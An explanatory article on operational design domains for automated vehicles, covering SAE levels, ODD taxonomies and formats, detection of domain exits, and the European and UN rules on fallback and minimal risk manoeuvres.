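# Operational design domains and the detection of domain exit in automated driving

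## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD, or "the domain") is the set of conditions a manufacturer designs a driving system to handle. These include the types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and sometimes a particular part of a city. Engineers and regulators use the term for vehicles that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves, because their hardware and software cannot handle every road in every condition.

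Suppose a car has an automated driving system for motorways. Its operational design domain is an example from the *OpenODD Concept Paper* by ASAM, a standards organisation for vehicle development and testing: a four-lane divided motorway, in dry conditions only. The driver joins the motorway, switches the system on and starts answering messages, as its design permits. Half an hour later it is raining hard. Only the weather has changed, but the system is now outside its domain, and its design does not allow it to carry on as before. It can ask her to take over and keep driving for the few seconds she needs. If she does not respond, it can bring the car to a stop.

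### Where the term comes from

Most other documents borrow their definition from J3016, a recommended practice of the engineering association SAE International that also sets out the levels of driving automation. *J3016* (2021) defines the domain as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". Its examples are restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. The list is open, so a maker may add any other condition.

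The first edition of J3016, published in January 2014, relied more on the term "driving mode", meaning a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a jam. In the September 2016 revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), "operational design domain" became the preferred term for many of those uses. Unlike a driving mode, an operational design domain belongs to a particular system and limits it. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022) traces SAE's wording to a definition that the US Department of Transportation issued in 2016. SAE's revision dates from the same year, so either organization may have borrowed from the other.

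The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent and lists "driving mode" among the deprecated terms. The British standards catalogue marks the ISO/SAE text as current but under review, and a project page of the same title at DIN, the German standards institute, shows work on a successor from August 2023. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a critical study of the levels from January 2026, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues still treated the 2021 text as the prevalent taxonomy. SAE offers J3016 as a vocabulary for voluntary use, and it imposes no requirements.

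### The driving task, the levels and the stop at the end

The levels are based on the driving task, which covers everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road and reacting to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time.

At Level 2, the system both steers and controls speed while the driver constantly watches the road and supervises the system. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task inside its domain; the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, no driver is needed inside the domain because the system can also end the drive safely by itself. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers only Levels 3 to 5. Under ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a specification for describing domains, a Level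 5 system has an unlimited domain and so cannot leave it.

An automation level alone conveys little about a feature. SAE International calls the levels "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different divisions of labour, but Kim and colleagues complain that people still read them as a ranking. A Level 4 shuttle that never leaves a campus may be able to drive on far fewer roads than a Level 2 family car. This is why *Narrow frame provides safety*, a primer from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes a feature by its level and its domain together, such as Level 4 and "geo-fenced campus". Level 2 features also have domains, but the driver has to notice when the conditions are no longer met. Drivers may not know which tasks are theirs. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before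 any Level 3 car had reached their market.

Fallback is the response when automated driving cannot continue, either because something in the car has failed or because the car has left its domain. At Level 3, the person normally performs the fallback. The system issues what SAE International calls a request to intervene (a "transition demand" in UN rules) and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The driver does not have to stop the car. In one of SAE's examples, a car driven by a traffic-jam system reaches a crash scene, and the driver takes over and steers around it. At Level 4, the system must be able to perform the fallback itself and reach a minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue, whereas the 2016 edition had only "a condition".

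J3016 accepts either a stop in the current lane or a manoeuvre out of traffic, depending on the failure, the domain and the circumstances. A drafting comment on the coming UN rules, which use the term "mitigated risk condition", is similarly broad. Its end states, as reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, range from stopping in lane to finding the nearest parking spot.

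The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), objects that Level 4 becomes circular if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach in the circumstances. Any system that can stop at all would then always reach it. A feature that merely brakes to a halt in its own lane would count as Level 4, and no features would remain in Level 3. Smith would distinguish the attainable condition, which is the best the system can do now, from the expected condition, which is the best a sound system could do given the vehicle and the road.

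Two of his cases show the difference. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no system could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets both standards. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, a stop in the lane may be all the system can attain, even though the car could have reached the shoulder. The system has failed, but that does not prove that anyone built it badly. Smith concedes that his proposal needs a line between the ADS and the rest of the car, and that the line is hard to draw. It is unclear, for example, whether a brake actuator is part of the ADS. Still, the proposal gives a usable answer for the car in the rain: a stop in a live lane would fall short, because rain alone does not keep a sound car from reaching a clear shoulder.

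### The domain as written and the conditions on the road

The operational design domain is a written description that stays the same for the whole drive, while the operational domain consists of the conditions the car meets at a given moment, such as the road, weather and traffic. Fraunhofer uses the terms this way and requires the system to check the operational domain continuously against the operational design domain. SAE's definition has no companion term for the car's actual surroundings. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames this omission for the many vague substitutes in the engineering literature, including "situation", "facts" and "operational world model".

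Shakeri's remedy is a small piece of mathematics. It starts from attributes, which are named conditions such as road type or the presence of pedestrians, each with a set of possible values. All combinations of those values form a space. (Shakeri calls the entire space the operational domain, a wider use than Fraunhofer's.) At any given time and place each attribute has one value, so the car's surroundings amount to a single point in the space. The operational design domain is a region of it, and a finite list of statements marks the region out. Shakeri's example has three:

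- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The car is inside its domain while all three conditions are true. Domain exit is the moment any of them becomes false, whether or not the system detects it. Even in this toy example, the boundary depends heavily on wording. The plain-language version lets the car drive "up to" 60 km/h, whereas the formula excludes exactly 60. The motorway car's "dry conditions" are even less precise, because no one has specified how much drizzle would end them.

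Under a note to J3016's definition of an operational design domain, a brief change in conditions is not necessarily an exit, because the automated driving system determines when a change calls for fallback. SAE gives the example of a Level 3 system whose domain requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines are obscured for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by using its map or following the vehicle ahead. When they disappear again for longer, it asks the driver to take over.

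Letting the system determine when an exit has occurred is sensible engineering, since a car that required its driver to take over at every faded line would be useless. But if an exit is defined this way, no system can ever miss one. A system can miss an exit only under a definition like Shakeri's, where exit depends only on the conditions and the text of the operational design domain. That text can still allow for short lapses, for instance by setting a maximum time without visible lines.

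### A permission with a boundary

A conventional car has no such boundary because its driver deals with whatever turns up. An automated system can do what its makers designed and tested it to do, and a good record on dry motorways is weak evidence about wet ones. Naming the conditions lets developers test whether the system is safe in them, whereas nobody can settle whether it is safe in general. If the evidence falls short even for the named conditions, the developer may have to restrict them further, according to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*. The system is permitted to drive only while the named conditions hold.

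Manufacturers describe the operational design domain for their own products, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Best Practice Establishes Commonly Defined Terms, Conceptual Framework for ADS ODD* reports, and the US Department of Transportation asked them in 2016 to define and document it. Public authorities then grant approvals and set conditions, which differ from country to country. French law uses separate terms for these two steps in automated transport services. The design domain is a property of the technical system, and the "field of use" consists of the particular routes or zones where the system runs, which must respect the design domain.

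This arrangement has an obvious weakness, because the maker draws the boundary and the maker's own system then determines whether the car is inside it. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition adds that the hazards a system can handle reveal its detection capabilities, which are probably a company's most sensitive data in terms of industrial secrecy. That gives makers a reason to publish coarse descriptions.

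A domain also needs a domain monitor, the function that compares actual conditions with the written ones while the car is moving. A map gives the road type and region, and a clock gives the hour, but the car may encounter rain, worn markings or dense traffic during the drive. The ministry therefore says that the listed conditions must be ones that the system can measure and observe, or that equipment outside the vehicle can observe for it. For example, a limit on rainfall is of little use in a car that cannot tell how hard it is raining.

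### What can go wrong at the edge

Under the University of York's guidance, a developer should demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by handing over to a driver or stopping. A vehicle can fail at any one of these tasks independently, and the remedies are largely different.

The response may go badly even when the system detects the exit. In the motorway example, the alert sounds on time, but the driver has been reading for half an hour and grabs the wheel without understanding what has changed. Or she does not react, and the car stops in the middle lane in poor visibility. The monitor worked in both cases, so any improvement has to come from the alert, the time allowed for the handover, or the choice of stopping place.

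A missed exit is a domain exit that the system does not recognise, so it keeps driving at the same speed with nobody watching. Rain can cause a missed exit because it can degrade the cameras and other sensors that are supposed to detect it. The French ministry points out that recognising the domain's border clearly assumes that perception is working normally, and that this assumption fails in practice when there are faults or changes in visibility, such as fog and rain. A false exit is an alarm raised while the car is still inside its domain, perhaps because of spray from a lorry on an otherwise dry road. A more sensitive monitor will usually miss fewer exits but raise more false alarms, each of which causes a needless handover or stop.

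The remaining case is a description gap, a situation that the written domain allows but the system cannot handle. Shakeri's three statements, a deliberately simple example, include no condition on weather, so a car built to them could enter thick fog at 55 km/h and still meet every condition. Better monitoring would not help, because the monitor would be correct that the car is inside its domain.

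The French ministry deliberately keeps individual hazards, such as a particular kind of road user behaving in a particular way, out of the domain description. It argues that drivers could not learn such a list and would find the system's handovers unpredictable. This is a good reason, but the system must then handle every hazard that can occur inside its domain. Requiring conditions to be observable has a similar drawback, because it excludes dangers that the sensors cannot perceive.

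A few words in the domain description can determine whether a crash counts as a missed exit or a description gap. For example, a car may aquaplane on water left in the wheel tracks of a motorway after the rain has stopped. If the maker wrote "no rainfall", the car was inside its domain and the description had a gap. If the maker wrote "no standing water", the car had left its domain and its monitor missed the exit.

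## How standards describe a domain

To write down a domain, an engineer needs a list of conditions that could matter and a way to mark which of them the system accepts. Public bodies and standards organisations have published several such lists since 2018, and the later ones borrow from the earlier ones. The lists supply a general vocabulary, from which each manufacturer selects the terms it needs for its own cars.

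### Three lists and a file format

In 2018, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, a report by Eric Thorn and colleagues. It includes an influential list that sorts driving conditions into six top-level categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints (such as speed limits and traffic), objects, connectivity, environmental conditions, and zones. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition drew on this report when it compared several countries' approaches in 2022. All of the approaches covered the fixed layout of the road, but they differed on whether a domain should include visibility, traffic density, traffic rules, connectivity and the behaviour of other road users.

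In Britain, Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), better known as PAS 1883, reduced the top level to three branches. Scenery covers everything that stays in place, environmental conditions cover weather, light and connectivity, and dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle itself. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is produced quickly to meet an industry's need and does not have the standing of a full British Standard.

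ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, adapts the British scheme into an international standard. It keeps the three branches and much of the wording, and adds attributes such as port zones and blurred lane markings. It also sets requirements for the format of a description, which PAS 1883 had left out. Both standards illustrate a weather-dependent speed limit with the same numbers, 70 without rain and 40 with it. PAS 1883 gives them in miles per hour and ISO 34503 in kilometres per hour, so neither pair is a recommendation.

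ASAM's OpenODD is a format for describing a domain that software can read. According to ASAM, Khastgir proposed the project, and work began in August 2022. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025, lists it as the current version and offers it for free. Bosch, Volkswagen and the UK's Met Office are among its authors. Users can write a domain as a spreadsheet, in the plain-text data format YAML or in ASAM's language for test scenarios, and convert between the three.

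### Reading the tree

All these schemes arrange attributes in a tree. In PAS 1883, for example, the scenery branch includes "drivable area", which is divided by type. One type is motorways, which are divided into those with and without active traffic management. A neighbouring branch lists road surface conditions: icy, flooded, wet, covered in snow or leaves, or showing a mirage, whose reflections can affect the sensors.

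A description can use attributes from any level of the tree. Under ISO's rules, choosing a parent attribute includes every predefined attribute beneath it, even those the description doesn't name. The entry "rainfall: permitted" therefore includes cloudbursts. A system that can handle only light rain needs a more specific entry, such as ISO's example limit of 2.5 mm/h. A permitted zone likewise includes everything inside it unless the description explicitly excludes something, so permitting a city district also permits its tunnels and level crossings.

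PAS 1883 shows two ways of stating what is permitted, a checklist with "yes" or "no" against each attribute and a series of sentences of the form "we allow" and "we do not allow". The checklist is easier to fill in, but it cannot record that one attribute depends on another. In Khastgir's example, the checklist lists motorways as permitted, while the corresponding text ends with an exception for motorways in rain.

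Converting one form into the other can also lose information. Khastgir reproduces the description of a trial held off the public road at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The checklist accepts snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the text allows both at any depth. Another of the text examples permits bends with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m. Taken literally, this means a radius of less than two millimetres, though the intended limit is presumably a radius of at least 500 m. A program would apply the limit as written, even though a person would correct it without noticing.

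A formal language avoids some ambiguity by classifying every situation as either inside or outside the domain. ASAM's concept paper, which came before the finished standard, requires this even for situations that a human reader would call uncertain. In one of the paper's draft notations, a motorway rule reads "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain".

### When a description leaves an attribute out

If a description omits fog, its writers may have considered fog harmless to the system, meant to forbid it, or not thought of it. ASAM's concept paper deals with this by applying one of two modes to the whole description. In permissive mode, anything in the underlying tree that the description omits is allowed. In restrictive mode, anything it omits is forbidden.

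The difference between restrictive and permissive descriptions grows when someone extends the tree. Suppose its rainfall branch contains low, medium, heavy and thunderstorm, and a later edition adds "cloudburst". A restrictive description still excludes cloudbursts, while a permissive one now includes them, even though its author has not changed it and no one has tested the car in such rain.

ASAM recommends the restrictive mode for a description as a whole, with explicit exceptions where needed. It quotes a British scenario-catalogue project, which argues from SAE's definition that engineers are unlikely to have "specifically designed" a system for something they did not foresee. The permissive mode is convenient for a very wide domain, because the author lists only the exceptions. Even then, ASAM advises stating numerical limits, because a permissive description that omits lane width would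 include lanes 1.5 m wide, which are too narrow for an ordinary car.

The restrictive mode also causes problems for attributes that always have a value, such as temperature, wind and light. If a restrictive description omits temperature, strictly no temperature is permitted and the car can never switch its system on. ISO lets authors leave out attributes that are irrelevant to the system, subject to the rules of the format. This solves the temperature problem, but the reader again has to guess why a description omits fog.

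The restrictive mode also requires the domain monitor to detect more conditions. PAS 1883 lists volcanic ash as an attribute, so under this mode ash lies outside the domain of every car whose maker did not mention it. If the car cannot recognise ash, the stricter wording does not make it safer. Driving into ash then counts as leaving the domain, but the car does not detect the exit.

### A motorway system written out

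The description below is an invented example. Its attributes come from the ISO and British taxonomies, and its rain limit is the upper end of PAS 1883's range for light rain.

| Attribute | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway with divided carriageways |
| Lanes | At least two in each direction, each at least 3.5 m wide |
| Lane markings | Clear; blurred or missing for no more than 3 s at a time |
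| Road surface | Dry or wet asphalt, without standing water, snow or ice |
| Rainfall | Below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute |
| Illumination | Day and night |
| Traffic | Cars, vans, lorries, buses and motorcycles |
| Own speed | Up to 110 km/h without rain, up to 80 km/h in rain |
| Anything else in the tree | Forbidden, except that wind, temperature and cloud cover may take any value |

The last row excludes road works, tunnels and slip roads without naming them, so the driver must take over before leaving the motorway. It also makes the traffic row necessary, because without that row the car could drive only on an empty road. And it forbids bridges, which have their own entry in the British tree and which the designer of a motorway system would certainly want to allow.

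In the first test, the car is travelling at 100 km/h at night on a wet three-lane motorway. The rain has stopped, the markings are clear, and the car enters fog in which visibility is 80 m. All eight named attributes are within their limits, but fog is not in the table, so the last row puts the car outside its domain. Under a permissive description, the car would still be inside. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs about 77 m to stop from that speed, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. If its cameras see no further than a person, it could not stop in time for a stationary obstacle.

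The second test is in daylight, with steady rain of 1 mm/h and the car again at 100 km/h. The rain is below its limit and the speed would be acceptable in dry weather, but the combination is not. The car can correct this by slowing to 80 km/h, a response that ISO also describes. After nine minutes at 1 mm/h, a shower raises the rate to 9 mm/h for one minute. With a one-minute average, the car is now outside its domain at any speed. If the maker had chosen a ten-minute average, the average would have been 1.8 mm/h and the car would have stayed inside.

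### Why thresholds are hard

Those two answers describe the same rain and differ only in averaging time. Khastgir therefore requires anyone who states a rainfall limit to give both the interval and the area over which it applies, such as a rain gauge read over one minute or a radar pixel of a given size. Rain can vary within seconds and within tens of metres, so the rate at the car may be well above the average used in the description.

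Everyday words for rain have no settled meaning either. PAS 1883 defines rain as light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and cloudburst beyond that, though users may substitute their own bands. One example in ASAM's concept paper defines light rain as less than 5 mm/h with drops smaller than 1 mm, so rain at 4 mm/h with drops that small is light by that definition and moderate under PAS 1883. A separate ASAM example defines rain as heavy above 5 mm/h if the drops are larger than 1 mm, so rain at 6 mm/h with smaller drops is neither light nor heavy under the two examples. The Olympic Park trial permitted rainfall up to 10 mm/h, which falls in the PAS 1883 heavy band. The term "moderate rain" therefore doesn't set a boundary unless the maker gives a number.

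Drop size matters because the same volume of water can affect a sensor differently depending on how it is distributed. Other weather is even harder to quantify. PAS 1883 grades snowfall by visibility, with snow classed as heavy below 500 m, because meaningful snowfall rates are difficult to measure and the damage may come from snow building up on surfaces. For fog and dust, Khastgir notes that visibility measures human perception and applies directly only to sensors that work at the same wavelengths as the eye. A camera and a radar may therefore fail at different distances.

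Attributes also interact. Khastgir asks developers to consider combinations such as high rainfall with a strong breeze. The motorway table sets no limit on wind, so in a gale with light rain the invented car is inside its domain but may be in serious danger. Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, since eight attributes with three bands each give 6,561. Most authors will write down the few interactions they know about, such as the one between rain and speed, and hope that the attributes are otherwise independent.

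ISO allows short lapses in the required conditions, as SAE does with faded lane lines. ISO's example is a domain that permits heavy rain for up to two minutes, and the car must remain safe throughout that time.

### The conditions of a planned deployment

A city that wants to know whether a driverless shuttle can work in its streets starts by describing the conditions the shuttle would be expected to encounter there. ISO calls this set of conditions the target operational domain. Because it describes the environment, it applies to every system that might work there, and a city council can include it in its procurement documents before choosing a supplier.

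In ASAM's example of such a comparison, a city can have traffic at up to 60 km/h, high traffic density, and fog, rain and snow, and only lorries are excluded. The vehicle can travel at 50 km/h and handle medium density, sunshine and rain, but not cyclists. The speed difference is harmless because the vehicle only has to cope with traffic at 60 km/h, not drive that fast itself. However, high density, cyclists, fog and snow all occur in the city and lie outside the vehicle's domain, so ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive there in automated mode.

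ISO is less strict. It accepts that a target operational domain will often be wider than the operational design domain, and calls for measures to reduce the risk, including fallback when the vehicle meets a condition it cannot handle. Under ASAM's reading, the shuttle stays out of a city where it sometimes snows, whereas under ISO's it may run there if it can recognise snow and respond safely.

### Monitoring, which the standard leaves out

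Although much depends on recognising snow, the scope of ISO 34503 expressly excludes "the monitoring requirements of the ODD attributes", and PAS 1883 has the same exclusion. Both documents still touch on monitoring. A short clause in ISO 34503 requires the system or a remote dispatcher to be able to compare the defined domain with current conditions. The purpose is to predict an approaching boundary early enough to issue a transition demand, switch to a reduced mode or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

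ISO also calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, including a check that the system does not switch on in the wrong conditions. But the clause gives no figures for how accurately a car must measure rain, how often it must check, or how long before an exit it must give warning. A manufacturer can therefore follow the specification closely, produce a clear and testable description, and still sell a car whose monitor detects only half the exits. Like the French ministry, ISO wants attributes that the system can check while driving, but this affects how the description is worded and does not set a standard for the sensors.

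### Deriving a domain from data

In all the schemes described so far, experts write the description before or during development. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving it from recorded conditions instead. They argue that experts can often give sensible ranges for individual parameters but cannot say how the parameters depend on each other, particularly when weather is involved.

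Their method treats each recorded set of conditions as a point in a space, as Shakeri's does. Some points are known to belong to the domain and others are known not to. Every inside point becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new situation x, the method combines the values α₁(x) to α_N(x) of all these functions into a single score:

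α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded points contribute 0.5 and 0.4 and the others almost nothing, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The situation is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer holds back some of the inside points and states what share of inside conditions the method may wrongly exclude. Every known outside point must score below the threshold by a margin. If one does not, the method narrows the function that contributes most to its score, and repeats this until all outside points meet the requirement.

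In the motorway example, suppose the recordings include safe driving at 110 km/h in the dry and at 80 km/h in rain of 2 mm/h. A simpler method that encloses all the points in one convex shape would also admit 95 km/h in rain of 1 mm/h, halfway between the two, which the table forbids. Christensen and colleagues criticise convex shapes for this kind of overreach. With enough recordings, including some from the forbidden region, their method could follow the true boundary without anyone writing a rule for it. It also gives the same result whatever the order of the data, which helps an assessor reproduce it.

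The method has considerable drawbacks, though. A threshold on a sum of bell curves cannot go into an owner's manual, and a regulator cannot read it as they would read "no road works". The method limits false exits by capping wrongful exclusions. It is sure to exclude recorded conditions that lie outside the domain, but for unrecorded ones there is only a mathematical proof of convergence that depends on its assumptions. Experts must still use their judgement to label which recordings count as inside. If the recordings include no measurement of standing water, the resulting domain omits it too, so the problem of omitted attributes remains. Christensen and colleagues validated the method on synthetic data and an aviation case, so its value for cars has yet to be shown.

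### Adding probabilities

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) keeps the tree and adds how often each condition occurs, for use in testing. A learned system, such as one that detects obstacles in camera images, will always make some errors, so a tester can only estimate its error rate, and the estimate depends on the mix of test cases.

Wiesbrock shows that measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases, using the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A test set of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures gives an accuracy of 94%, and the reverse proportions give 86%. The actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany gives 90.7%. The same arithmetic applies to a motorway system tested on dry and wet roads. A test set that covers every branch of the domain once may still give a misleading error rate, because rare conditions count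 as much as common ones.

The model's author states how likely each value of an attribute is on its own and describes the dependencies with functions, such as the effect of season on temperature. An algorithm then calculates the joint probabilities. This is much less work than filling in a table for every combination. Wiesbrock's worked example is a self-driving train. The method yields test samples in realistic proportions and a criterion for when to stop testing.

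The probabilities depend on place and season, however, so they describe a target operational domain better than the design of a vehicle. The same car would need different probabilities for Norway and Spain, but its permitted rainfall would stay at 2.5 mm/h. The probabilities also don't change which conditions are permitted. Fog that occurs on one day in a thousand is still either permitted or not, and sampling in proportion to frequency will put very little of it into the tests. A developer would still have to test rare and dangerous conditions far more often than their frequency suggests, and then correct for this when calculating the overall error rate.

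## What regulators require at the edge of the domain

Vehicle regulations supply a few of the figures that ISO 34503 leaves out. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a public authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it (type approval). In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and individual states decide who may run driverless cars on their roads. The manufacturer defines the domain under both systems, but regulators differ in how tightly they limit it and in what they expect of the car when the domain's conditions no longer hold.

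### Ten seconds on the motorway

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h two years later. The regulation limits the domain to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Within those limits, the manufacturer declares its own conditions. One country's authority approves the vehicle type, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval.

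The system must recognise every situation in which it has to hand back control, and the manufacturer must list the types of situation this covers. The system must also detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors, and respond by slowing down, not switching on or handing back control.

Regulation 157 treats domain exits differently depending on whether they could be known in advance. A planned event is one known in advance, such as reaching the exit where the driver's route leaves the motorway. The transition demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in the ten seconds allowed for a response, and braking at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal upper limit for such a stop, takes another 163 m. The demand must therefore come at least 524 m before the exit. At the regulation's original speed limit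 of 60 km/h, the minimum was about 200 m.

An unplanned event is one that is likely to happen at some point but is unknown in advance. The regulation's examples include road works, bad weather and missing lane markings. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects such an event.

After demanding that the driver take over, the system keeps driving, although it may slow down, and it must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, the system begins its own stop, called a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. The rule keeps the car from braking to a halt in motorway traffic before the driver has had time to take over.

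For an unplanned exit, those ten seconds fall after the permitted conditions have ended, so the system has to drive safely outside its domain for a while. Suppose the invented motorway car is travelling at 80 km/h in rain of 1 mm/h when a shower of 9 mm/h begins. The system issues its demand only when the one-minute average reaches the limit of 2.5 mm/h, after about 11 seconds. If the driver does nothing, the car travels more than 500 m through the shower before it stops. A careful manufacturer will therefore set the written limit well below the heaviest rain its sensors can handle.

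### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

Regulation 157 is written for vehicles with somebody in the driving seat. Vehicles that need no driver come under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. It applies to vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a set area or between fixed points, and to automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

Here too the manufacturer establishes the conditions and boundaries. The vehicle must work out whether it may switch its system on, detect when any condition no longer holds, and anticipate exits. The regulation names the conditions that it must at least be able to recognise:

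- rain and snow
- time of day
- light intensity
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- the category of road
- the geographical area, where the domain has one

The list includes no accuracy figures and omits the state of the road surface. A manufacturer would have to deal with standing water, for example, under the general duty to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

When the vehicle reaches the boundary, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn the on-board or remote operator, if it has one. It must stop "in the safest possible place", normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². A remote operator may help but may not drive the vehicle. The vehicle may set off again only when its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. A shuttle whose domain excludes snow may therefore have to wait at the roadside until the snow stops.

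Read literally, the rule requires a car to stop whenever it leaves its domain. A manufacturer can avoid some of these stops by making the domain's limits depend on conditions, as the motorway table does with its lower speed limit for rain. A car that slows down in time then stays within its domain. The Commission's definitions also include temporary speed reductions among the responses to difficult conditions.

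Frequent stops also count against a vehicle, since the approval tests must confirm that it does not disrupt traffic, for example by blocking a lane "because of too many MRMs" (minimal risk manoeuvres). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment, addresses one kind of false exit in valet parking. If the car only appears to have left its domain, perhaps because its positioning was briefly inaccurate, and then confirms that it is inside, it may continue its trip at once. The amendment adds a speed limit of 30 km/h and a set of parking tests but leaves the general rules at the boundary unchanged. It also prepares the way for valet parking in unlimited numbers, whereas the EU small-series scheme caps a type of driverless vehicle at 1,500 registrations a year.

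According to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a non-binding guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the approval authority mainly verifies the manufacturer's evidence and chooses which tests to witness or repeat. Some physical tests are compulsory, and the authority must also check a number of critical situations. The regulation lists reaching the boundary of the domain as one of these situations, but the guide gives no advice on the regulation's paragraph about that boundary.

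The authority must leave out any standard test scenario that is outside the domain, so a manufacturer that excludes road works has less to demonstrate about them. This follows from treating the domain as a limited permission, but it makes safety depend heavily on the monitor, because a car that fails to recognise road works may never have been tested on driving through them.

The on-board recorder also captures less about missed exits than about recognised ones. The vehicle must store the start of every minimal risk manoeuvre and, where appropriate, its cause, so a recognised exit leaves a record. Leaving the domain is not itself on the list of events to record. After a missed exit, the stored data may therefore show nothing unusual unless a collision or an emergency manoeuvre follows. The manufacturer would then have to compare the time and position with weather records to find out what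 happened.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for Regulation 157, adopted two texts that cover automated driving far beyond motorways. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview from a vehicle security company, describes them as two legal routes for the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, whether they use type approval or let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

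Regulation 185 is not yet in force and cannot be before about 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month period for objections. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties disagree. For the global regulation, each party is expected to start the process of incorporating all or part of it into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. A party that cannot do so gives written notice of the reason.

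The manufacturer defines the domain, and under Regulation 185 a national authority assesses the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the lawyer Gardner's summary in *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). Inside the domain, it must handle normal traffic, critical situations and failures.

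The Forum's 2019 framework document, from which the work developed, already called for vehicles that detect when the conditions of their domain are no longer met and then bring themselves to a minimal risk condition. The new rules differ depending on whether the feature relies on a person. The first type, ADSF-1, has a "fallback user" who must take over on request, and AUTOCRYPT reports that the system must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle goes to a mitigated risk condition, the new name for the stable end state. The second type, ADSF-2, needs no fallback user.

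The Forum amended the fallback requirements shortly before adoption, and experts still disagree about how to explain them. They are drafting a guidance document that adds examples and interpretation but no new obligations. One draft implied that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard for the final stop. SAE International objected in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), and proposed text requiring both types of feature to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the domain. Four days later, another proposal recommended deleting a related explanation of how the two types differ, because the expert group had not fully explored the question. The draft guidance therefore still leaves open the dispute Bryant Walker Smith described, over whether any stop a system can manage is good enough.

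Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after approval and report safety-related incidents and failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a compromise on the wording of the draft guidance's passage on "ADS operation outside the ODD". The experts replaced "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" and joined two items in the list of cases with "or", presumably so that either one is enough. The neutral phrase suits an event that may be nobody's fault, such as a sudden hailstorm. Reporting still depends on someone detecting the exit. A car with a poor monitor will produce fewer reports than a car with a good one, so comparing the two by their reports would mislead a regulator.

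The guidance is not final either. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the Forum will consider a revised version in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, by which time Regulation 185 could already be in effect.

### When a new city counts as a new domain

An approval to run shuttles in one city may also cover a second city, depending on how the operational design domain describes location. If the description names the first city, the second is outside the domain, but if it lists only attributes, such as urban roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h and light rain, the second may already be inside.

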